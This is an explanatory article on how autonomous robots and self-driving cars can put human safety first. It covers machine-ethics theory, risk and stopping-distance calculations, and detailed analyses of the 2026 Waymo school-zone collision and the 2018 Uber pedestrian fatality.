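# Human safety as a priority in the split-second decisions of autonomous robots

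## What it means for a robot to put human safety first

Machine ethics is the study and design of machines that take moral considerations into account when choosing how to act. It differs from computer ethics, which deals with what people do with computers. Self-driving cars, factory robots and care robots all choose their own movements close to people, often many times a second, so nobody can approve each choice beforehand. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) took driverless trains as an early case. They wrote that such machines face "split-second decisions that could have life or death implications" and that the trains of their day were "ethically oblivious". Most people would demand that these machines put human safety before any other goal, but it is much harder to put that demand into a form that still works when a machine has about a second to act.

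The demand that robots put human safety first is older than the robots themselves. According to Roger Clarke, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov and his editor John W. Campbell formulated three Laws of Robotics in 1940. The laws first appeared two years later in Asimov's story "Runaround". Mitchell Waldrop coined the phrase "machine ethics" in a 1987 magazine article. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) treated Asimov's idea as a technical problem and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. Researchers held a first symposium on machine ethics in 2005.

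### Four kinds of ethical agent

A machine can have moral significance without reasoning morally. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher Moor distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. Examples include a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design, usually as safety features, such as cockpit devices that warn pilots when the ground or another aircraft is too near. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about many kinds of situation and works out what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do this too, and also has consciousness, intentionality and free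 will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

A car that brakes whenever its radar detects an obstacle within a fixed distance is an implicit agent. A car that estimates and compares how likely each available path is to injure someone is closer to an explicit agent. Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents and thought that stopping at implicit ones was "to be content with too little". That judgement is less obviously right for a machine with a second to act, because the safeguards of implicit agents, which Moor described as "designed reflexes", work quickly.

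Whichever kind of agent they build, designers also have to decide where its moral judgments come from. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, described two approaches for cars. In the first, set out in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (Goodall, 2014), the vehicle compares its situation with stored situations and takes the action that a person or group has specified. In the second, people score possible responses to a set of training scenarios, and a program learns from the scores to classify responses it has not seen before. People can inspect the written responses of the first approach, but these can go wrong in an event that nobody anticipated. Learning extends the car's responses to new events, though investigators may be unable to retrace how the program reached them.

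Some early programs combined the two. The Metric of Evil, from research funded by the US Army, uses a formula written by its designers to add up the "evil" of each consequence of a battlefield action. The designers then adjusted the weights until the output matched an expert panel's ratings. An older program called Jeremy multiplied the intensity, duration and probability of an outcome's utility, all three estimated by the user. Goodall (2014) reviewed these programs in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* and concluded that they showed automatic solutions to ethical problems were possible, though calibration and uncertainty still needed much work. The programs advised people who had time to think, whereas a robot in traffic has to find its own inputs.

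### What Asimov's First Law leaves open

The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction", to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires obedience to human orders except where they conflict with the First, and the Third requires the robot to protect itself except where that conflicts with the other two. The order of priority is clear, since no order and no loss to the robot can justify an injury, but the laws omit most of what a machine would need in order to follow them.

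Start with the word "harm". Goodall pointed out that a car which took the law literally might refuse to brake before a collision, because braking would first give its occupants whiplash. The law contains no scale on which whiplash counts for less than death. Weld and Etzioni tried to supply a formal substitute, a constraint that they called dont-disturb. It names a condition C that the agent must not spoil. If W₀ describes the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the agent's j-th action, then a sequence of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) when:

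for every j from 1 to n, if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ.

If C contains variables, the condition applies to every instance of C. In one example, a software agent must free disk space without deleting files that aren't backed up on tape. Before adding an action to its plan, the agent tests each of the action's effects against each constraint. If it finds a threat, it can establish that the effect was already true at the start, prevent the circumstances that would produce the effect, remove the danger (by backing up the file, for instance), or reject the action and look for another. Each test is quick, taking time that grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. The constraint takes priority over the user's orders, as in Asimov's laws.

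So a machine can check a version of the First Law, but somebody has to write C, and that person decides what counts as "harm". Weld and Etzioni also made three assumptions that don't hold on a busy street: that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects.

Their constraint covers only damage that the agent itself causes, not harm it allows through "inaction". Moor observed that a thorough reading of that word might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm to strangers. Goodall considered a narrower case, in which an automated car is stopped at a crosswalk while a pedestrian crosses, and a distracted human driver approaches from behind at 30 miles per hour. The automated car can detect the danger and pull into the next lane, but the driver may then carry on and hit the pedestrian, because he needs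 about 40 feet to stop in dry conditions once he starts to brake. If the automated car stays put, it may absorb much of the impact, at some risk to its passenger. A car that minimised total harm would stay even if the collision left the passenger quadriplegic, a result that Goodall thought most people would reject. A rule that requires rescue only when the harm to the rescuer is "comparable" needs a threshold, and nobody has defined one.

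The First Law does not include probability. Asimov's robots know what will injure someone, but a real vehicle can only estimate it. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a car deciding whether to change lanes. The car is 90% confident that there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk ahead, estimates a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and is 98% certain that its blind spot is clear. Multiplying the first two figures gives a 63% chance that a real person is about to step out, against a 2% chance that another vehicle is alongside. Depending on how one reads it, a law against injury forbids both staying in the lane and changing lanes, or forbids neither. To choose, the car needs to compare the risk of each action, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause.

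The law also does not cover choices between people, where every available action endangers somebody. Choosing the action with the least total harm sometimes gives a perverse answer. If a car that minimises expected injury cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, it will always hit the one wearing a helmet.

### Where a priority can enter the machine

Robots that move among people sense, predict, plan, and act in a loop. Designers can build a priority for human safety into any of these four steps.

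A robot's sensing system turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "pedestrian" that has a confidence score. Designers can prioritize human safety by setting a low threshold, so that the robot treats an object as a person even when the score is fairly low. This also makes the robot brake needlessly for bags and shadows.

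In the prediction step, the machine estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Designers who want to protect people can make it prepare for the worst movement a person might make instead of the most likely one. Goodall gave one reason they cannot do this everywhere. Some drivers approach a stopped queue at high speed and move into a turning lane at the last moment. Until then, the manoeuvre looks exactly like the start of a rear-end crash. A car that took evasive action every time would do so many times a day and would itself be a danger.

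When most people speak of a machine's decision, they mean planning. The planner is the software that generates candidate trajectories, each a path with a speed at every point, then compares them and picks one. Allen and colleagues distinguished hard constraints, which a planner can never violate, from soft constraints, which it may stretch in pursuit of other goals. Philosophers similarly distinguish absolute duties from duties that other duties can outweigh. Allen and colleagues called the result of using such constraints "bounded morality", and they expected it to work only in situations that fit the constraints its designers had foreseen.

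To act, the robot sends commands to its brakes, steering or motors, which carry out the first fraction of the plan before the loop starts again with new readings. A separate component can make a last check and change any command that would bring the robot too close to a person or make it press too hard against one.

The step in which a designer places a safety rule matters because errors in one step affect the later ones. A rule in the planner protects only the people detected in the sensing step.

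### Risk in ordinary driving

Goodall argued that an autonomous vehicle settles moral questions all the time, most of them far from any crash. Discussion of machine ethics in cars has often begun instead with the trolley problem, a thought experiment about choosing who dies. A loaded tractor-trailer at 100 km/h needs eight seconds to stop, and a passenger car needs three. No system can reliably predict what everyone nearby will do in that time, so any useful speed carries some risk. The vehicle, or its programmer in advance, must decide how much risk to accept and how to divide it. The vehicle's position in the lane, the gap it leaves beside a pedestrian and its distance from the car in front all affect the amount of risk and who bears it. Human drivers make the same choices by habit, but once software fixes them, any imbalance is repeated over millions of miles and leads to actual crashes.

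A patent by Dmitri Dolgov and Christopher Urmson (2014) describes a vehicle in the middle lane of a freeway with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To minimize the total danger, the vehicle would move away from the truck and towards the small car, which Goodall noted would transfer risk from one party to another without anyone's consent. A patent by Eric Teller and Peter Lombrozo (2015), awarded to Google, describes a vehicle stuck behind a truck that hides the traffic light. It assigns penalties to the dangers of changing lanes for a better view by multiplying each danger's magnitude by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, which makes a penalty of 1. Losing the information from a camera in its current position has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, which also makes a penalty of 1.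 Goodall cautioned that these magnitudes are only examples and that a working system might use others. But whatever the numbers, adding up penalties this way does not make human safety a priority, because enough small inconveniences can still outweigh it even when it has a very large weight.

The lane-position case suggests that safety engineering can't avoid moral questions, because an engineer who minimises total danger still decides who bears more of it. Having the car simply obey traffic law isn't enough either. Goodall borrowed an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin in which a branch blocks the lane. A sensible driver crosses the double yellow line when nothing is coming, but a car that strictly follows the law waits until someone clears the road.

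Goodall answered nine objections, of which he thought perhaps the strongest was that if automated driving will reduce deaths overall, more people will die if ethical research delays it. He answered that a lower total can hide a shift in who dies, for example if fewer people die in cars and more die on bicycles, and that the public may refuse a technology whose behaviour it finds unacceptable. He added that the safety benefit was still speculative, but this was a judgement on the evidence in 2014 and is the part of his answer that later data could most easily change. Krügel's survey on risk in traffic gives some support to his view that people care how risk is distributed. Participants' preferences differed significantly from simply avoiding collisions, and they said they were willing to take on risk themselves for the benefit of other road users, though answering the survey exposed them to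 none.

### Four tests of a usable priority

A priority for human safety is usable if designers can state it in quantities the robot can compute, if it produces an action before the deadline, if it still works tolerably well when the robot's perception is wrong, and if outsiders can check it.

The First Law can't be effectively computed, and neither can many broader principles. Allen and colleagues noted that some key ethical principles seem to have this problem because the consequences of any action are essentially limitless. Risk is easier to compute, provided someone assigns values to the possible outcomes. For its own decisions about safety improvements, the US Department of Transportation recommended a value of $9.4 million for preventing one death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. At those rates, one statistical life is worth about 707,000 hours of travel. A planner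 can use this comparison, though many people will dislike it.

A decision method can miss its deadline because it is too slow or because it produces no answer. The robot in "Runaround" gets stuck between obeying an order and protecting itself. A car stuck in the same way might stop suddenly, which is often unsafe on a fast road. Goodall saw comparing risks as an advantage here because it always produces some action, even if only to hold course. A method that does produce an answer can still be too slow. Weld and Etzioni rejected full optimisation because in the worst case the agent would have to examine every possible plan, but they admitted that their own constraints could make a planner search much deeper or never finish. The car cannot leave a split-second decision to its passenger either, since highway design guidance allows a driver 7 to 14 seconds to perceive and react to an unusual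 situation at 100 km/h.

Perception will sometimes be wrong, so it matters how a method fails. Weld and Etzioni's guarantee holds only while the agent's information is complete and correct, and lapses without warning otherwise. A tolerable method loses performance gradually. As the robot becomes less certain of what lies ahead, it slows down and leaves more room, so the first effect of a mistaken label is delay rather than injury.

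Commercial interests can make a car's priorities hard to check. In principle, investigators can go through the risk calculations after a crash and find out why the car behaved as it did, but Goodall warned that the manufacturer may treat its tables as proprietary and that the workings of learned components may be impossible to reconstruct. Owners have a strong incentive to prefer a car that protects its own occupants, and a manufacturer could quietly satisfy them with software too complex for anyone to prove it. He concluded that testing by government or the industry might be necessary. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, proposed making the reasoning explicit before a crash happens. They translate ethical imperatives into design decisions and safety management practices, and justify these with an assurance case, a structured argument of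 the kind that safety engineers already write.

A machine could pass all four tests without understanding what a person is or caring whether one gets hurt. Philosophers dispute whether such behaviour should be called "ethical". On a common view, only a sentient being with free will can be a moral agent. Moor replied that a chess program plays good chess without consciousness because it receives adequate information and processes it well. The comparison is weakened by the lack of agreement about what counts as acting well, whereas everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess. Allen and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether a computer with the right program would have a mind. They set aside whether machines could really be moral agents and asked only how to make them act "as if" they were. Moor considered computers' lack of common-sense knowledge a more serious objection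 than their lack of consciousness, because computers work best in well-defined domains and ethics depends heavily on knowing how the ordinary world works.

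## How much can be decided between detection and impact

A decision can protect a person in a vehicle's path only if the vehicle still has room to carry it out. That room depends on the vehicle's speed, the delay before its brakes act and how hard it brakes. For a speed v, a delay t and a constant deceleration a, the stopping distance is:

d = vt + v²/2a

The first term is the distance the vehicle travels during the delay, and the second is the braking distance. When the speed doubles, the first term doubles and the second quadruples. The grip between tyres and road limits the deceleration, a. On a dry road, 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) is a plausible value for hard braking. Goodall's distracted driver, who needed about 40 feet to stop from 30 mph, would be slowing at roughly 7.4 m/s².

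If the vehicle runs out of room, similar arithmetic gives its speed at impact. A vehicle that starts at speed v and brakes over a distance s is still moving at speed u, where:

u² = v² − 2as

A car halfway through its braking distance still has 71% of its original speed, so the last metre or two of braking removes far more speed than the first.

### The delay in machines and people

A machine's delay comes from sensing, computing and braking. A scanner that sweeps the scene ten times a second can register a new object up to 0.1 seconds late, and the system may wait for further sweeps to confirm the detection. The computer then has to label the object, predict its movement and plan a response. After that, the brakes need a moment to build up force. Manufacturers rarely publish how long each stage takes. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gave none of these figures when it described the Santa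 Monica collision discussed below.

Human delay has similar parts. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, simulated a driver travelling 1.5 seconds behind another car at 15 m/s (about 34 mph). When the car in front braked hard, the simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 seconds to abandon the current plan, and 0.2 seconds to move a foot between pedals. The driver's car travelled 21 metres in those 1.4 seconds.

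No single number describes human reaction time. In a simulator study at the University of Leeds, drivers typically responded 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after an oncoming car began drifting into their lane. At first nobody could tell whether the car would return to its own lane, so the delay didn't necessarily mean that drivers were inattentive. In real traffic, it is often unclear when to start measuring reaction time. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) describes a way to measure it from the first evidence that contradicts what a driver expected.

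With braking at 7 m/s², the formula gives these stopping distances for the 1.4-second delay and for a hypothetical machine with half of it:

| Speed | Braking distance | Stopping distance, 0.7 s delay | Stopping distance, 1.4 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 3.2 m | 7.9 m | 12.6 m |
| 17 mph | 4.1 m | 9.4 m | 14.8 m |
| 25 mph | 8.9 m | 16.7 m | 24.6 m |
| 40 mph | 22.8 m | 35.4 m | 47.9 m |

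At 25 mph, halving the delay saves 7.8 metres. Slowing to 17 mph and keeping the longer delay saves 9.8 metres.

### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody on board struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that let it drive without a human under stated conditions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, released preliminary findings on 3 March.

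According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street. The road was dry and the light was good. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round to its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not require an ambulance.

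The point of impact matters because the girl was running from the car's left to its right, and she had crossed most of its width when its right-hand side hit her. If the car had arrived slightly later, it might have missed her. Early braking can therefore help both by lowering the speed and by giving the person time to get clear.

The NTSB's preliminary findings include the 17 mph but not the impact speed or the time of detection, which come only from Waymo. The company said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and cut the car's speed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car would have had more than five times as much kinetic energy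 at impact with the human driver.

Those two speeds imply a difference in reaction time. Suppose that the car and the imagined human both brake at 7 m/s² from 17 mph and that the girl comes into view at the same distance. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres, while slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The car must therefore have started braking 2.3 metres sooner, which is 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. If both braked at 9 m/s², the difference would be about 0.23 seconds. If the imagined human took 1 second to respond, the car took about 0.7, though Waymo has confirmed neither number.

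### What a lower speed would have changed

By the same figures, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been going 2 mph slower. Rearranging the impact formula gives v² − u² = 2as. For the actual car, in miles per hour, the left-hand side is 17² − 6² = 253, while a car travelling at 15 mph needs only 15² = 225 to stop. The result holds for any value of a, because both cars brake at the same rate over the same distance. At 7 m/s², the slower car would have had 40 centimetres to spare, and in practice a little more, because it would also have travelled less far during the delay.

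This result assumes that the girl came into view at the same distance from the car, that the braking was constant, and that Waymo's impact speed is roughly correct. Since 17² − 8² = 15², the slower car would still have stopped short if the true impact speed was anything below 8 mph.

Driving 2 mph slower would have given the imagined attentive human most of the advantage that Waymo attributed to its technology. At 15 mph, with the 1-second delay assumed above, that driver would have hit the girl at about 8 mph instead of 14.

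But the car was well below the 25 mph speed limit where the collision happened, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. At 25 mph, even a car that started braking at the same point would have hit the girl at 19 mph or more, since 25² − 253 is 372, the square of 19.3. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that a higher speed would have made the collision much more severe, and that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones while many people do not.

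It is still unknown whether the car kept to the 15 mph limit inside the zone. On the assumptions above, it began to brake about 12 feet before the impact and roughly 28 feet after the zone ended. A car leaving the zone at 15 mph could reach 17 mph in those 28 feet with gentle acceleration, so a speed of 17 mph doesn't show that the car was speeding inside the zone.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, is investigating this earlier stage of the drive. Its investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), opened on 28 January and covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency is examining whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, and noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It described the vehicle that hid the girl as a double-parked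 SUV, but the NTSB, working from video, placed it in a queue at a stop sign. The difference could affect the judgement about caution, because a queue of cars outside a school is a sign that children may be getting out.

NHTSA later asked Waymo how its cars set their speed in school zones, how they detect children and how the ADS reached the decisions that led to the collision. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions without the answers. Neither agency appears to have published final findings by 9 November 2026, when *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported a further federal investigation of the company.

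### How the reference driver works

Waymo's figure of 14 mph comes from a reference driver, a computer model of an attentive human that engineers use to judge how an ADS performed in the same situation. The company did not say which model it had used. Its established model is NIEON ("Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict"), which estimates how long an attentive driver would take to respond, measured from when the situation first becomes surprising. The faster the evidence of danger builds, the sooner the modelled driver responds.

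In June 2026, Waymo and Delft University of Technology published *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, which describes a more ambitious successor called ReD (Reference Driver). ReD models which manoeuvre the driver chooses as well as when the driver reacts. It is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats behaviour as an effort to keep surprise low. Every 0.2 seconds of simulated time, the model perceives, predicts, checks its plan and acts.

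The driver model uses looming, the rate at which an object grows in the driver's field of view, to represent how a driver perceives a vehicle ahead. Looming below a threshold of 0.00215 radians per second has no effect in the model. At that threshold, a driver 50 metres behind a car of ordinary width would not notice the gap closing until the speed difference reached about 3 m/s. This is one reason people react late to braking far ahead.

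The model then generates a range of possible futures for the other vehicle. It favours those in which the vehicle obeys the rules of the road, until the vehicle starts to break them.

Next, the model compares the likely results of its current plan with the best results it could hope for. The shortfall is its surprise, written ε. The model adds up surprise over time:

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ + λεₜ

E is the accumulated evidence that the plan is bad, and λ determines how quickly it builds up. While E is below 1, the model extends the existing plan. When E reaches 1, the model discards the plan and searches for a new one, trying 100 candidates in each of ten rounds and narrowing the search towards the best. A severe threat can push E to 1 within a few steps, while an ambiguous one takes longer.

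The model adds up each candidate's scores for keeping up speed, staying in lane, avoiding harsh braking or steering, avoiding collisions and keeping a safe margin. The penalty is 10,000 points for a collision at a relative speed of 10 m/s and 15,000 for leaving the road, so safety has a large weight in the reference driver's decisions but not strict priority.

### How well it matches real drivers

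Schumann and colleagues tested the model on three kinds of conflict between cars. For a car braking ahead, they compared 896 simulations with a meta-analysis of human brake response times and with data on how hard people braked in real driving in the United States and Africa. Like human drivers, the model responded sooner and braked harder in more urgent situations. For the oncoming car, they used the Leeds study, which had 21 or 22 human responses for each of three angles of approach. At the middle angle, where no escape route was clear, most of the people crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs.

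The third comparison is the most persuasive because the researchers did not adjust the model's settings to fit it. They kept the settings they had chosen by hand to fit the first two comparisons and simulated a Canadian experiment in which another car turned right into the driver's lane without giving way. The experiment provided 26 human responses for each of two versions, one in which the other car stopped first and one in which it didn't. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. Like the human drivers, the model crashed often in the harder version and seldom in the easier one.

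The model does not match human drivers in every respect. When the oncoming car entered only part of the lane, the model typically steered at least half a second later than people did. Its reaction times also varied less than theirs because it represents one driver with fixed settings. In the harder version of the Canadian experiment, about a tenth of participants crashed without noticeably reacting, possibly because they were distracted, and the model does not include distraction.

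Removing the build-up of surprise made the model replan at every step, so it reacted much faster and avoided every crash in the harder Canadian version. But when the oncoming car entered only part of the lane, the model braked early, stopped in that car's path and usually got hit, because a stationary car cannot move sideways. A shorter delay helps only if the machine uses the time well. In Santa Monica the correct response was easy to find, since the queue filled the lane to the left and the girl was running to the right, but in other emergencies an instant reaction can be wrong.

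None of these tests involved a pedestrian. According to the paper, the model needs further perceptual measures to represent someone stepping into the road, and more work on people hidden behind obstacles. Both situations arose in Santa Monica, so the published tests of ReD cannot confirm the 14 mph figure. Waymo made that claim in January, months before the paper appeared, so NIEON is the more likely source.

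### Who sets the human standard

Waymo employed four of the ReD paper's seven authors and paid TU Delft for parts of the research. The paper discloses this, along with related patent applications. Waymo uses the resulting model to assess its own cars. These ties don't make the model wrong, and *Nature Communications* published the paper after peer review. The code is available for research, including benchmarking, so any researcher can look for cases where the model makes human drivers seem worse than they are.

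A more serious concern is that the results depend so much on the choice of settings. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo compares its system with NIEON when deciding whether it passes, and that changing NIEON's response time makes the test stricter or more lenient, which resembles choosing a faster or slower part of the human population. In Santa Monica, on the same assumptions as before, a human who braked 0.1 seconds sooner would have hit the girl at about 12 mph, and one who braked 0.1 seconds later at about 16 mph. Schumann and colleagues found that ReD's results also depended heavily on λ and on the cost of a collision, both of which they set by hand.

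Waymo presents ReD as a benchmark for a "careful and competent" driver, a phrase that echoes the legal standard. But the paper's test of the model was how closely it reproduced the behavior of ordinary participants, most of whom crashed in one of the scenarios. Evaluating ten times as many plans lowered the model's crash rate in that scenario from 82.3% to 51.6%, but made it less like the participants. A regulator might well prefer this stricter version. Someone other than the manufacturer should make that choice, before seeing how the manufacturer's car performs.

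To check Waymo's claim that its car outperformed an attentive human in the Santa Monica crash, outsiders would also need to know when the girl came into view, when the brakes took effect and what response time the model assumed for the human. Waymo has published none of these details, so the claim, though plausible, is unverified.

Even a perfect model of reactions would leave out part of careful driving. Waymo's comparison puts the human "in this same situation", which appears to mean at the same 17 mph, but a careful driver who had just dropped someone off outside a school might have been going more slowly. Waymo says ReD can also model a driver who anticipates risks before any conflict starts. This is closer to NHTSA's question about caution, but the three published comparisons tested only what drivers did after a conflict had begun.

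### Speed and spacing before the emergency

With a delay of 0.7 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the Waymo car had about 8.9 metres between the point where the girl came into view and the point of impact. It could have stopped within that distance from any speed up to about 16 mph, while a human with a 1-second delay could have done so from just under 14 mph. In this case, the machine's faster reaction raised the speed from which it could stop in time by about 2.5 mph. That benefit is real, but it disappears if the planner sets a speed 3 mph higher for passing a line of stopped cars.

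A car has more room to react if it leaves a wider gap when passing stopped vehicles. A child between two of them becomes visible when the line from the car's sensor past the corner of the nearer vehicle reaches her. Suppose she stands half a metre beyond that corner and 10 centimetres back from the vehicle's side. A sensor passing 1 metre from the side can first detect her when it is 5 metres short of the corner, while one passing at 2 metres can detect her from 10 metres. Doubling the sideways gap doubles the warning distance, although a car on a narrow street may not have room to move over.

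At low speeds near hidden pedestrians, most of what a priority for human safety can achieve depends on these earlier choices. By the time the girl appeared, the car could do little except brake as hard as possible, and a system designed only to avoid obstacles would have done the same. The more important choice was how much travel time to give up, on a street full of children, for a danger that had not yet appeared. A planner can spend several seconds on that choice before anyone steps out, if it treats a gap between stopped cars as a place where a child might be.

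## Recognising that a person is in danger

Information about a person in danger passes through four stages before it reaches the planner, and a mistake at any stage can make the planner decide without taking the person into account.

Detection separates a solid object from the background in the camera, radar or laser data. If it fails, the planner treats the space as empty road. Classification gives the object a label, which determines how the software predicts it will move. Software that labels a pedestrian "vehicle" will predict that she will follow the lane. Tracking links the object's positions from one reading to the next, which gives its speed and direction. When a track breaks, the software treats a walking person as a new object that has not moved yet. Even with the right label and speed, the software can wrongly predict that the person will be outside the car's path. It can also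 lose track of a person after an impact, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023.

Small error rates add up across the four stages. If each stage handled 99% of people correctly and the errors were independent, about 96% of people in danger would be identified as such in the data the planner receives.

### When to brake for a possible person

Software is never certain that an object is a person, so designers have to decide how probable a person must be before the car brakes. Let p be the probability that a person is in the car's path, C_miss the harm from failing to brake for a real person, and C_false the cost of a hard stop for nothing. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Braking is the better choice when:

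p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss counts 1,000 times as much as a needless hard stop, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

Such a low threshold makes a car brake very often. Suppose a car passes 50 doubtful objects an hour, such as bags, shadows and bushes, and each has a 0.2% chance of being a person in its path, which is above the threshold. The car will stop hard 50 times an hour, but only about once in ten hours will it stop for a person. The formula justifies these stops only because it treats the harm from a needless stop as small and fixed. On a busy road, a sudden stop can injure passengers or cause a crash from behind. If a lorry is following so closely that a needless stop is a fiftieth as bad as failing to stop for a person, the threshold rises to about 2%.

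Rear-end crashes are a familiar problem for test fleets. Uber's self-driving cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the fatal one described below. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Inattentive drivers could explain many of these, so the figure doesn't show how often needless braking caused them.

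A car can also do something between braking hard and doing nothing. Lifting off the accelerator carries very little risk, so it makes sense at a much lower probability of danger than an emergency stop does. If the object is far away, waiting for another sensor reading may resolve the uncertainty without adding risk. At 43 mph, however, the car travels about 19 metres for each second it waits.

### The crash in Tempe

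At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV under the control of Uber's experimental ADS struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors had first registered her 5.6 seconds earlier, when it was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The NTSB used the car's own data to work out what the software made of her during those seconds:

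| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
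| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert to the operator and a plan to slow gradually |

Uber's software detected the person, but its later stages failed. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane had the goal of travelling along it. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded the object's earlier positions, which together would have shown steady movement across the road towards the car's lane. It therefore treated the person as a new object each time, either standing still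 or about to move away along the adjacent lane.

Even if Uber's software had labelled her a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured movement, but only while it kept labelling the person a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one. Uber had reason to expect people to cross away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians, and its training prepared them for this.

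The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but another design decision then delayed its response. Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up very abruptly, the system held off for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but the system didn't alert her when the delay began. If the collision was still avoidable after that second, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe.

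The threshold formula shows the weakness of this design. Holding back can be right when the alarm is probably false and waiting for another reading would do little harm, and the NTSB accepted that a short suppression may be technically reasonable in a system under development. But the car was only about 22 metres from an object it had been detecting for more than four seconds. Not braking hard once a crash had become unavoidable is harder to defend, since the design gave no value to a slower impact.

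Uber's car hit the woman at 39 mph. According to the impact formula, it would have hit her at about 18 mph if it had begun braking at a full 7 m/s² when it recognised the emergency. Uber's software could not have done this even without the one-second delay, because it let deceleration increase by only 5 m/s² each second. Full braking therefore took up to 1.4 seconds to develop, which was longer than the car had left. Without the delay, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 mph or more. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been in the low 20s.

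The Volvo's own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, varying the woman's speed and direction in 20 ways. The car missed her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the simulation probably overstates how well the system would have performed. Closed-track tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, give Volvo's results some independent support. In those tests, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

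All of this left the human operator as the main protection if the software missed a pedestrian. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about two seconds before impact. At that moment the software was still predicting that a bicycle would travel along the next lane.

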